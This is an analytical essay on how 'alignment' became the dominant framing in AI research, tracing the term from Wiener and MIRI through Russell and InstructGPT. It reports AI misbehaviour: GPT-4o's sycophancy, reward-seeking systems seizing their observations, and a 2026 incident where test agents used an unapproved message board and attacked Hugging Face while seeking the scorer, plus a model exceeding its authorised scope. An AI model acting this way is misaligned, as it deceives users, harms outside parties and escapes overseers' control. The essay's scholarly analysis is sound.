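# How "alignment" became a dominant framing in AI research, and what it makes hard to question

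## What a research framing is, and four claims about alignment

AI alignment is the aim of making an AI system's behaviour or goals match what some person or group intends or values. The word began as one research community's technical term. Companies now use it when they explain a faulty product to the public, and many people treat the aim as plainly good. Critics object that calling a fault an alignment problem assumes what sort of problem it is and, by implication, who should fix it. People also mean different things by the word, since a system could match a person's instructions, preferences, interests or moral values, and these can conflict.

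Alignment is one part of AI safety, the research community and agenda concerned mainly with misaligned, misused or uncontrollable advanced AI. Some of its members worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The field's scope is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think that many safety researchers would accept a much wider definition that includes any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This would include work on biased hiring software. But they argue that, in practice, safety researchers often speak and act as if the field were about catastrophes from future systems, and treat bias and privacy as marginal.

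AI ethics is the research community and agenda concerned mainly with discrimination, accountability and other harms of AI systems in use. The labels "ethics" and "safety" are slightly misleading. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that discrimination by a police system is a safety matter for the people it affects, and that concern for distant generations is an ethical position. They also find that the two communities have much in common, including worry about competitive pressure on companies and support for many of the same regulations.

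### Entman's four functions

A framing is a way of posing a problem that determines what is wrong, what causes it, how to judge it and what remedy fits. The idea comes from communication research. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to select certain parts of a situation and make them "more salient" in a text, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, so as to promote a problem definition, a causal interpretation, a moral evaluation or a recommended treatment. His example was the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the source, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. A text need not include all four elements.

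Entman thought that what a frame omits could matter as much as what it includes. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% took the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance of no deaths, 22% did. This is good evidence that wording can reverse a quick choice by people with no stake in the matter. It is much weaker evidence about specialists who argue over a problem for years, and Entman did not expect a frame to work on everyone.

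His account of the debate before the 1991 Gulf War is closer to the case of a research field. American politicians argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or to try sanctions first, with war likely later. Hardly anyone in power argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat that view as news, few members of the public adopted it, and politicians felt no pressure to widen the debate. Entman added, crediting the sociologist William Gamson, that once people widely accept a term, a speaker who uses a different one risks losing credibility or not being understood.

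### One chatbot update under four framings

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Within days, users complained that it flattered them absurdly. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. This fault is called sycophancy, and it includes worse things than flattery. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

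OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains a model update's sycophancy in alignment terms. The company trains a model partly by having it write responses, scoring them with several reward signals and adjusting the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believed that this change, together with others, had weakened the main signal that had kept flattery down. In this account, the problem was behaviour that departed from the company's published principles, and the cause was a reward for the wrong thing. OpenAI judged the launch "the wrong call". Its remedies were new tests for sycophancy, more attention to testers' impressions and a rule that bad behaviour could block a launch. An earlier notice, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,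 described such measures as steps to "realign" the model.

This framing leaves out who gets to decide that the reward was wrong. The people who tried the update in trials had liked it, so the model was doing rather well by the standard of what users chose when asked. OpenAI overruled that standard afterward by appealing to users' longer-term welfare. It was probably right to, but diagnosing a faulty signal doesn't explain why the company should be the one to decide.

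US state and territorial attorneys general (2025) treated sycophancy as a consumer protection issue. That December they wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, and cited OpenAI's own explanation. They too blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer, and said that developers had given it too much influence. But they treated the result as a dangerous product. They called sycophantic outputs "dark patterns", designs that impair people's autonomy, and listed suicides, hospital admissions and a murder among the reported harms. Several of those cases involved other companies' chatbots, so the list does not show what the April update did. They put their moral judgement in legal terms, saying that the companies might be breaking duties to warn users, to keep defective goods off the market and to avoid unfair practices. This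 approach leads naturally to on-screen warnings, outside audits and product recalls. The attorneys general left the companies to work out how to train a model that does not flatter, and what a chatbot ought to say where no law applies.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a third account, which starts with the business. It draws on a New York Times investigation that included more than 40 interviews with current and former employees. The version OpenAI released, known internally as "HH", had won its trials partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. The team in charge of the chatbot's tone said it felt off, but OpenAI went with the trial results. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had opened a discussion channel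 about it. If the employees are right, the episode owes less to a missing test than OpenAI suggested, and more to the weight the company gave to return visits.

In the business framing, flattery comes from a firm's need for people to keep coming back, and the remedy is to change what the firm measures and pays for. The attorneys general also drew on this remedy when they asked companies to separate revenue decisions from safety decisions. OpenAI replied that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return to things they find useful. The business framing does little to show whether flattery would appear without the profit motive. It probably would, since a charity that trained on the same clicks would reward the same agreeable answers.

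The remaining framing concerns whether anyone should supply such a product. OpenAI's staff argued about this in 2020 over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to give people artificial friends. Many users fell in love with these friends, and some said they needed them to manage suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought the arrangement too risky, but colleagues replied that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In this framing, the cause is the decision to supply the product, the judgement is that the supplier knew enough not to, and the remedy is to withhold it. This leaves out the people who want the product. Fortune (2026) reported a revolt when OpenAI announced that it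 would retire GPT‑4o altogether in February 2026, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day.

All four accounts could be true of the same week in April. They differ on the remedy and on whom to blame: the engineers who set the reward, the seller, the managers who set growth targets, or whoever approved the release. Answering such questions is a large part of what framings are for. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) held 57 interviews with AI professionals and found that one of the main difficulties frames helped these professionals with was assigning responsibility for AI's effects on society.

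### The four claims

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) write that AI safety has become the "dominant framing" for assessing AI and is "overshadowing AI ethics". They are making two claims, that the safety framing has succeeded and that it has damaged a rival. Complaints about alignment usually combine these with two others.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
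| --- | --- | --- |
| **Uptake:** alignment became a default framing | Researchers, funders and officials outside the founding community pose problems as alignment problems without arguing for the choice | The word stays in a few laboratories and forums, or people adopt the word and go on naming other causes and remedies |
| **Moral standing:** people treat alignment as an obvious good | Writers use "aligned" as praise without saying whose intentions or values they mean | Writers regularly defend the aim, or describe aligned systems that they consider harmful |
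| **Crowding out:** alignment took attention from other framings | Other framings get less money, research or coverage than they would have had otherwise; in experiments, reading about one risk lowers concern about another | Other framings hold their ground or grow in the same venues and budgets while alignment grows |
| **Closure:** objections to alignment's premises do not get a hearing | Editors, funders or leading researchers ignore or turn away such objections without answering them | Objectors publish in the field's own venues, receive replies and sometimes change plans |

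None of these claims implies another. Researchers can adopt a vocabulary because funders ask for it while privately thinking little of it, which would be uptake without moral standing. Crowding out is harder to establish than it looks. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers in a year, 100 of them on ethics and 50 on alignment, and some years later publishes 10,000, with 500 on ethics and 1,500 on alignment. Ethics has fallen from 10% of the field to 5%, but the number of ethics papers has grown fivefold. Whether alignment reduced work on ethics depends on how many ethics papers would have appeared had alignment stayed small, which nobody can observe. Paper counts can only make displacement more or less plausible.

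Closure needs a different kind of evidence from the other claims. A field can be full of argument and still be closed, like the politicians who debated the timing of a war but never the alternative to it. Disputes about the best way to align a model are therefore weak evidence either way. Stronger evidence would come from how people respond to the objection that alignment is the wrong goal, or that no one should build the system. A critic who gets a careful reply has had a hearing, even if they lose the argument. The GPT‑4o case doesn't support the strongest version of the claim, because OpenAI employees had argued about whether to supply companion chatbots, and the side that wanted to stop partly got its way.

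Both camps complain of closure. Bristow and colleagues record ethics researchers who say that the alignment side has diverted funds and attention and dismissed their expertise, though some on the alignment side dispute the imbalance of resources. They also record alignment researchers who say that critics answer them with words like "fearmongering" instead of arguments, and that they have faced professional punishment for raising their concerns. These reports are evidence of how people felt treated. To learn how common such treatment is, one has to look at what happened to particular objections.

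Evidence about AI safety as a whole may also not apply to alignment, since safety includes work on misuse, such as help with weapons, that has nothing to do with a model's goals. Silva and Oduro expected research on racial harm to stay out of the venues where safety research appears. Silva sets a useful standard by stating in advance that they would be wrong if such research increased alongside safety research at the mainstream machine-learning and language-processing conferences.

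### The rival explanation

A framing may spread because the problem it describes is real. For example, a researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. The fault later appeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users, for roughly the reason alignment researchers would expect. People who see a prediction come true have a good reason to adopt the vocabulary of those who made it, which can explain their choice without reference to money or status.

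OpenAI released a less validating model, GPT‑5, in August 2025, and a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT‑4o did. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT had declared a "Code Orange" because the safer version was not connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Someone who had blamed the business model all along could also claim this as a successful prediction.

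The fault is real, which explains why people worry about it but doesn't explain why they treat it as a matter of alignment rather than product liability. Of the four claims, its reality accounts well for uptake and partly for moral standing. It explains less of the crowding out, because discrimination by AI systems is also real, whether or not models flatter. People do stop reopening questions that the evidence has settled, but this justifies closure only for premises that someone has examined.

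When and how the word "alignment" spread can help separate the explanations. If researchers and officials adopted it after failures they could inspect, whether or not they shared funders or colleagues with its first users, the problem itself would explain most of the spread. If it spread mainly through grants and friendships, something besides the problem contributed. Early adoption alone is ambiguous, since people who foresee a fault will also have a name for it before it happens.

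## Documents: how "alignment" became the name of the problem

For about half a century before they settled on the word "alignment", people worried about machines that pursue the wrong purpose. Dated texts show the change of name almost week by week, and several of the people involved wrote down their reasons. The texts explain less about why others followed, because hardly anyone who picks up a term records where they got it or what they would otherwise have said.

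### Before the word

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that only what its makers put into a machine can come out of it. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that a machine that learns can surprise its designer, and that if it also works faster than people, they may have no time to intervene. He imagined a factory, programmed for maximum output, that makes so many unsaleable bottles that it bankrupts its owner, and a military machine, trained on war games, that wins on points at the cost of the country's survival. He wrote that people who cannot interrupt such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

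Two other parts of Wiener's argument fit the later framing less well. He compared the machine to a slave whose owner wants him to be both clever and obedient, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". If that is right, the goal itself, a very capable machine that always does what people intend, may be impossible. Wiener also thought people's understanding of machines should improve as fast as the machines' performance, and he warned against assuming that the faster we use new powers, the better. In Entman's terms, he blamed speed as much as badly stated purposes, and patience was part of his remedy.

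No unbroken tradition connects Wiener to today's alignment researchers. In 2013 Jonah Sinick posted *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* on LessWrong, a forum where people discussed AI risk. He was struck by how much Wiener's article overlapped with the forum's themes. His post reads like the report of a discovery, which would be odd if his readers already thought of Wiener as a founder.

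Those readers called the problem "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defined the term as the production of actions that benefit and don't harm humans, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The year before, Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *Timeline of AI safety*, its stated mission until 2006 was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. Yudkowsky wrote that the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity", but admitted that twenty futurists would give twenty answers about which behaviour counted as Friendly.

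Yudkowsky's name for the goal, "Friendly AI", implied approval, since nobody wants an unfriendly AI. "Alignment" is a more neutral word, because a machine could be aligned with a dictator's wishes. If people now treat alignment as an obvious good, they can't have got that from the word alone. Yudkowsky's table of contents put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment, meaning giving the technology up, and a plus sign beside "selective support", so he had at least considered not building such systems before he rejected that option.

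### November and December 2014

The phrase "value alignment" was already in print by then, in Shapiro and Schachter's *User-agent value alignment* (2002). The paper addressed the principal-agent problem from economics, which is how someone who delegates a task can get an agent with different values to serve the delegator's aims. Here the delegator was a user and the agent was a piece of technology with a limited view of the world. Shapiro and Schachter proved that one can always create the conditions for trust between the two. Other researchers rarely cited the paper, and there is no evidence that anyone took the phrase from it.

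Most later users of the term trace it to an essay of 14 November 2014 by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) replied to "the myth of AI", a discussion on Edge, a website where scientists write for the public. Most of the other contributors doubted that AI would be dangerous. Russell told them that the worry was about machines that make good decisions in pursuit of a badly chosen objective, and had nothing to do with machines becoming conscious or malicious.

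He expected trouble for two reasons. First, the objective that designers give a machine may not match the values of the human race, which are very hard to pin down. Second, any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. He supported the first reason with a point about optimisation. If the state of the world depends on *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, the optimiser will often push the other *n* − *k* to extreme values, because doing so doesn't harm the objective and may improve it slightly. For example, a system told only to minimise a building's heating bill will turn the heating off, even in winter.

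Russell proposed that AI researchers change their field's aim from building pure intelligence to building intelligence "provably aligned with human values", which required solving "the value alignment problem". He dismissed regulation of basic research in one sentence as infeasible and misdirected. He compared alignment to containment in nuclear fusion research, which fusion scientists regard as part of their work rather than a demand from outsiders. AI researchers could accept this comparison without admitting they had done anything wrong, and it made the problem theirs to solve. Russell also wanted a solution for "relatively unintelligent" systems that share an environment with people, so from the start he used "alignment" for more than future superintelligence.

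Two institutes that studied existential risk shared the essay. Staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute told their readers that Russell had described the institute's own position. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) on 8 December, and mentioned in it that he was an external adviser to the centre. Both institutes had agreed with Russell before he wrote the essay, so their sharing it is poor evidence that it persuaded anyone.

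In the same few weeks, MIRI's researchers switched from "Friendly AI", which they were still writing in drafts of 23 October 2014, to "aligned AI", which they were using by 20 November. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which MIRI announced on 23 December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), defined a smarter-than-human system as "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. No smarter-than-human system existed, so by this definition no machine of the time was either aligned or misaligned.

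Most of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda was mathematics. They asked how a program should reason about a world that contains the program itself, and what it means to say that a deterministic machine "could have" acted otherwise. Their main physical example of unintended behavior was a small one, in which an automated search process, set to build an oscillator, turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. They concluded that designers of far more capable systems could not rely on testing alone. They also argued that a machine rewarded for what it observes would tend to take control of its own observations instead of doing the intended task.

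### Who chose the word

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, recalls that Russell suggested the term to the institute in 2014, before anyone had used it publicly. Someone who later asked Russell about this at an event reported that he denied coining the name. Both accounts could be right if Russell passed on a phrase he had heard elsewhere, or if he was thinking of the much older problem rather than its name when he answered. One of them may also be misremembering. MIRI's drafts don't settle the question, because its researchers had already used phrases like "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before they adopted "aligned AI" as a label.

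Bensinger's account of why MIRI dropped "value" is better supported. He says MIRI did not want people to mistake value learning, the problem of getting a machine to work out what to value, for the whole of alignment. Value learning was only one of six topics in the 2014 agenda. His other reason was that "value alignment" can sound like an effort to reconcile two parties who each have values, whereas Yudkowsky had used "values" for what humanity truly prefers. MIRI's titles fit this account, though the change took a while. In July 2016 MIRI was still calling a planned agenda "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". Taylor (2016) and her co-authors published it that month without "Value" in the title, but still cited Russell's essay for the two main obstacles.

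Yudkowsky avoided "control problem" because it sounded to him as if the rocket were already pointing the wrong way and someone had to wrestle with it. He avoided "AI safety" because it suggested an extra that engineers add afterwards, whereas bridge engineers have no separate theory for keeping bridges from falling down. These objections were about tone and accuracy, and he didn't mention competing for attention with research on discrimination. According to one forum user, some members of the community later recommended "alignment" to distinguish their topic from the other ethical and security concerns that "AI safety" had come to include. This is weak evidence that the name was used to set the topic apart, and it doesn't show whether research on the other concerns suffered.

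Russell never seems to have been very attached to the word "alignment". Asked about "provably aligned" in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he called it "a deliberately provocative statement", because proof and human values seem incompatible. In another essay for Edge, he conceded that people are inconsistent and weak-willed and that their values vary by region. The slides of Russell (2017) have "value alignment" as a heading, but there he set the field the aim of building "provably beneficial" systems, and the subtitle of his 2019 book uses "the problem of control". MIRI and the people around it were the ones who used "alignment" steadily.

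### How it spread, 2015 to 2020

In the first big public statement on the subject, leading AI researchers endorsed the worry, or a mild form of it, without calling it "alignment". The statement was an open letter organised in January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with powerful technologies. It asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the first 70 or so signatories included the president of the main AI association, a research director at Microsoft, all three founders of Google DeepMind, and Yudkowsky. *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), the version printed in the association's magazine, kept the same wording. More than 11,000 people have since signed the web version, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial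 Intelligence* (2015).

Attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, publicly endorsed the word two years later. The organisers collected proposed principles, had small groups revise them and then surveyed everyone present. They kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported, according to Future of Life Institute writers. Under one of these, titled "Value Alignment", highly autonomous systems should be designed so that people can be sure their goals and behaviour will align with human values. The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because it measures agreement among people who had chosen to attend, on wording they had helped to write. California legislators later reproduced the principle word for word in a resolution, which is on record at LegiScan, a service that tracks American bills.

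The Future of Life Institute's principles did not specify whose values were meant. Institute staff acknowledged that the principles would mean different things to different people, and they interviewed signatories to find out what each had in mind. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, raised an objection the same month. It reported that AI researchers who were pressed on whose values they meant typically answered "the user's values", which an economist would call preferences. If that was a fair sample, some people in the field already had customers in mind five years before a company applied the word "alignment" to a product.

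The term then spread partly through people who knew one another. Bensinger suggested it to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a blog called *AI Control*. In that email thread he tied it to the relationship between AI developers and the AI they build. Christiano was still using "control" in 2016, but by 2018 he had renamed the blog *AI Alignment*. Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of new research, in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing such work, opened that July. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, date the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, in work on very advanced AI, and find that academics and company researchers picked it up over the next few years.

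By 2020 the term was reaching people outside the field. Wikipedia's editors replaced the older term "motivation control" with "alignment" in April, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* introduced the word to general readers in October. Newcomers now learned about the subject under that name, regardless of their opinion of MIRI.

This is good evidence that people took up the word. The dates also weaken the rival explanation, that people adopted the framing because the problem was real, because no company had yet put a chatbot in front of hundreds of millions of people. Those who adopted the word between 2014 and 2018 had the oscillator, some similar oddities and an argument about what more capable machines would do. They may have found the argument convincing on its merits, and Christiano certainly thought hard about the problem before he took the name. But the word often reached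 people through colleagues, and we can't tell from the documents whether the argument or the colleague persuaded them.

### InstructGPT and the new meaning

In 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. Such a model is often a poor assistant. If asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests, because web pages contain lists like that. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that such models could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful, and continued, "In other words, these models are not aligned with their users". Jha and colleagues quote this passage as the best-known example of a newer sense of the word, in which an aligned system reliably does the task people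 give it.

OpenAI's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the resulting models were called InstructGPT. The method had four parts:

1. **Demonstrations.** About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, using roughly 13,000 prompts.
2. **Ranked outputs.** For some 33,000 other prompts, a model produced between four and nine answers each, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.
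3. **A reward model.** The team trained a second model to give each answer a score that predicts the contractors' choices. If two answers differ in score by *d*, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers the higher one is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores mean 50%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from the first step answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the model to raise its scores. The team subtracted a penalty when the model strayed too far from its starting point, because a model that chases the score alone will find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

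The results were very good given that the extra training used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, but it did no better on tests of social bias.

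These results mostly measure what OpenAI's contractors liked. Contractors who had supplied no training data gave similar verdicts, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned the tastes of a few people. But the original contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, mainly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim that this was the right group. Readers who later spoke simply of "aligned models" dropped this qualification.

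The meaning of "aligned" had changed considerably since 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein used it for a property that only a smarter-than-human machine could have, and that they thought nobody could be confident of without new theory. After InstructGPT, a company could make a small existing model more aligned in a few days, report the improvement as a percentage, and expect customers to notice it. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT later in 2022, and the thumbs-up signal in the 2025 sycophancy episode was another reward of the same general kind. One reader who discussed Russell's essay online had anticipated the term's commercial use, advising MIRI that "goal alignment" would appeal to a firm that wanted its trading software to keep making money, whereas talk of friendliness and the fate of humanity would not.

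Christiano, who had helped develop the training method years earlier, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, which presents the work as practice, on the models of the time, for aligning more powerful ones. It is therefore too simple to say that a company took over a word that belonged to others. The word was also loose before the paper used it. Yudkowsky had once defined alignment as the whole topic of building advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes. Christiano objected that this would include AI ethics and even ordinary work on making AI more capable, and that people who defined the word so broadly couldn't complain when others stretched it.

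The new meaning made the problem easier to see, since anyone could look at a false or insulting answer. The rival explanation, that companies adopted the term for failures their own staff could inspect, is therefore stronger from 2022 onward. But it explains why companies worked on those failures better than it explains the name. "Quality" or "reliability" would have described most of what InstructGPT improved. OpenAI's researchers called it alignment because several of them were already alignment researchers.

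### Alignment as a condition of release

In July 2026 the danger that MIRI had written about arose in the product that OpenAI sold. Between 11 and 13 July, intruders attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had been running them in a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), it reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.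 METR concluded that they seemed to be looking for information on how the test's scorer worked, more than for the answers.

This is close to what Soares and Fallenstein had expected of a machine that cares about its measured reward. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to break into Hugging Face. The fault lay in what the agents pursued and how far they went, and they harmed a company outside the test. People who had warned about such behavior for a decade can fairly count this as a successful prediction, and a stronger example of one than sycophancy.

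Other framings also fit the facts. A security engineer would start with the isolation that failed. A lawyer would ask who is liable when a company runs software that attacks another company, and a critic of the industry would ask why OpenAI was training agents to hack at all. The agents were in a hacking test, where breaking into computers was close to their assigned task, so the incident is better evidence that agents ignore limits than that they form their own goals.

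Two months later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Giving up a scheduled launch hurts a company, so this is better evidence of real concern than any mission statement. But the account is one news agency's summary of another outlet's report, and OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons to be careful, having recently broken into someone else's servers. Reuters's headline called the tests "safety" tests.

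Both events support the rival explanation's premise that the problem is real, but they give less support to its conclusion. By 2026 "alignment" had been the ordinary word for more than five years, so these failures can help explain why people keep it and take it seriously, but not why they adopted it. They also don't settle what the word should mean. Russell's 2014 essay was about the values of the human race, whereas Astra failed a test of whether it kept to what OpenAI had permitted. A model could pass that test while doing something most people would object to.

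## Theory: why some framings spread and settle

Shapiro and Shachter used the phrase "value alignment" in print in 2002, and hardly anyone noticed. Russell used it in 2014, and within six years a version of it was the name of a research field. Both uses concerned an agent whose aims differ from those of the people it serves, so the wording alone can't explain why only the later one caught on. New technologies lead to what Anthis and colleagues call framing contests, in which professionals, users and journalists each promote the account they favour. Sociologists and political scientists have developed several theories of who wins these contests, using cases as far from AI as whaling, arms control and phrenology. The theories are compatible, and each is most useful for working out what we should not expect to find.

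### Officials who need advice

Officials who don't understand a problem can't easily say what they want done about it. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise in international politics, argued that this gives influence to epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. The process runs roughly as follows:

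1. A crisis or a growing technical muddle leaves officials unsure what will follow from their choices.
2. They look for someone to interpret the problem, since raw data would not help them.
3. The community explains what causes what, and in doing so rules out some policies before anyone votes on them.
4. Members take posts in ministries, agencies and advisory bodies, and their view of the problem outlasts the crisis.

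California's resolution on AI, which copied the Asilomar principle, fits the third step because specialists had supplied the terms as well as the advice. But a resolution commits a legislature to very little, and Haas accepted that politicians sometimes consult experts only to justify what they have already decided. He recommended testing for real influence by comparing governments and organisations where the community had been active with those where it had not, and by comparing policy before and after its involvement. If governments that had never dealt with alignment researchers began to name the same causes at the same time, his account would explain little.

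Alignment researchers may not be an epistemic community. Soares and Fallenstein judged progress by mathematical understanding, while the InstructGPT team judged it largely by what contractors preferred, so they hardly shared a standard of evidence. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, allowed for looser groups, arguing that the American experts behind nuclear arms control were several factions with common ground against their rivals. That description fits alignment researchers rather well, but accepting it makes the theory easier to satisfy, because nearly any set of allies has some common ground.

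Haas's sharpest test for telling an epistemic community from an interest group is how its members respond to evidence that undermines their beliefs about causes. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, he wrote, whereas an interest group would carry on. He mentioned atmospheric scientists who stuck to their scientific beliefs against the immediate economic needs of the company they worked for. The test is difficult to apply to alignment because it involves beliefs about future machines, and evidence rarely undermines those enough to oblige anyone to withdraw. For example, some people said in 2014 that alignment needed new theory. Chatbots that follow ordinary instructions after a little extra training might seem to count against that view, but those people can reply that they meant far more capable machines.

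Haas also noticed that members of a group find it harder to recant their beliefs because they give one another moral support for views that outsiders find odd. Some closure could arise this way without anyone intending it.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that researchers had barely developed the theory since 1992 and that most had studied groups of scientists, one case at a time. People seldom write case studies of experts nobody listened to, so the theory may look more reliable than it is.

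### Researchers who want to change their field

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, began with researchers rather than officials and treated them much as sociologists treat political movements. A scientific/intellectual movement lasts for a limited time, and its members organise to promote a programme that others in the field find contentious. The label is not pejorative, since an online glossary entry, Concept Cartography's *scientific/intellectual movement (sim)*, gives the movements behind gender studies and disability studies as examples.

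Muehlhauser (2014) quotes the theory's four propositions in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with the main direction of their field. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to money, jobs and prestige, and if its members can meet potential recruits regularly. Its success also depends on members describing their ideas in ways that fit what people in the field already care about.

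These conditions explain the contrast between 2002 and 2014. Shapiro and Shachter had a proof in 2002, while Russell in 2014 had a leading textbook, sympathetic institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, a ready audience on LessWrong, and a comparison with nuclear fusion that let AI researchers take up the problem without embarrassment.

The proposition about status fits this case less well. Yudkowsky, who held no academic post, had been pressing a similar worry since 2001, and his circle had an institute and a forum long before Russell wrote his essay. Status seems to have mattered more for the movement's spread than for its start. One case can't refute the proposition, which is only about what is likely. The theory would fail more seriously if alignment had spread just as fast among researchers whom the movement's money, forums and recruiters never reached, and only fieldwork and funding records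 could show that.

MIRI knew about this theory. Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, interviewed Frickel for its website in July 2014, about four months before its researchers adopted "aligned AI". Frickel told him that in applied terms the theory was something like a recipe, still being developed, for organising experts to change a field. There is no evidence that MIRI followed the recipe. But a close match between a theory and a movement is weaker evidence for the theory when the movement's leaders have read it.

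### Who counts as a member

Researchers in a growing field have to distinguish it from others. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) described how scientists do this by choosing features of their work that contrast well with a rival's and presenting them to the public or to officials. If they persuade their audience, they gain authority, money or freedom from interference. The features they choose depend on the rival. John Tyndall, who promoted science in Victorian England, stressed its useful facts when he wanted to set it apart from religion, and its abstract theory when he wanted to set it apart from engineering. Gieryn didn't accuse him of bad faith, because both descriptions of science were accurate.

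Scientists also blur a boundary when that suits them better. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences argued that the government had no need to restrict basic university research because the research did not significantly help the Soviet military. The panel also argued that such research was essential to American technology and deserved more resources.

Russell's fusion comparison did some of this kind of blurring by moving a worry about AI from outside the field to inside it. In the same essay, he dismissed regulation of basic research. The later advice to say "alignment" drew a line instead, since it was meant to keep the topic separate from other ethical and security concerns. Christiano also drew a line when he complained that Yudkowsky's definition of alignment included AI ethics.

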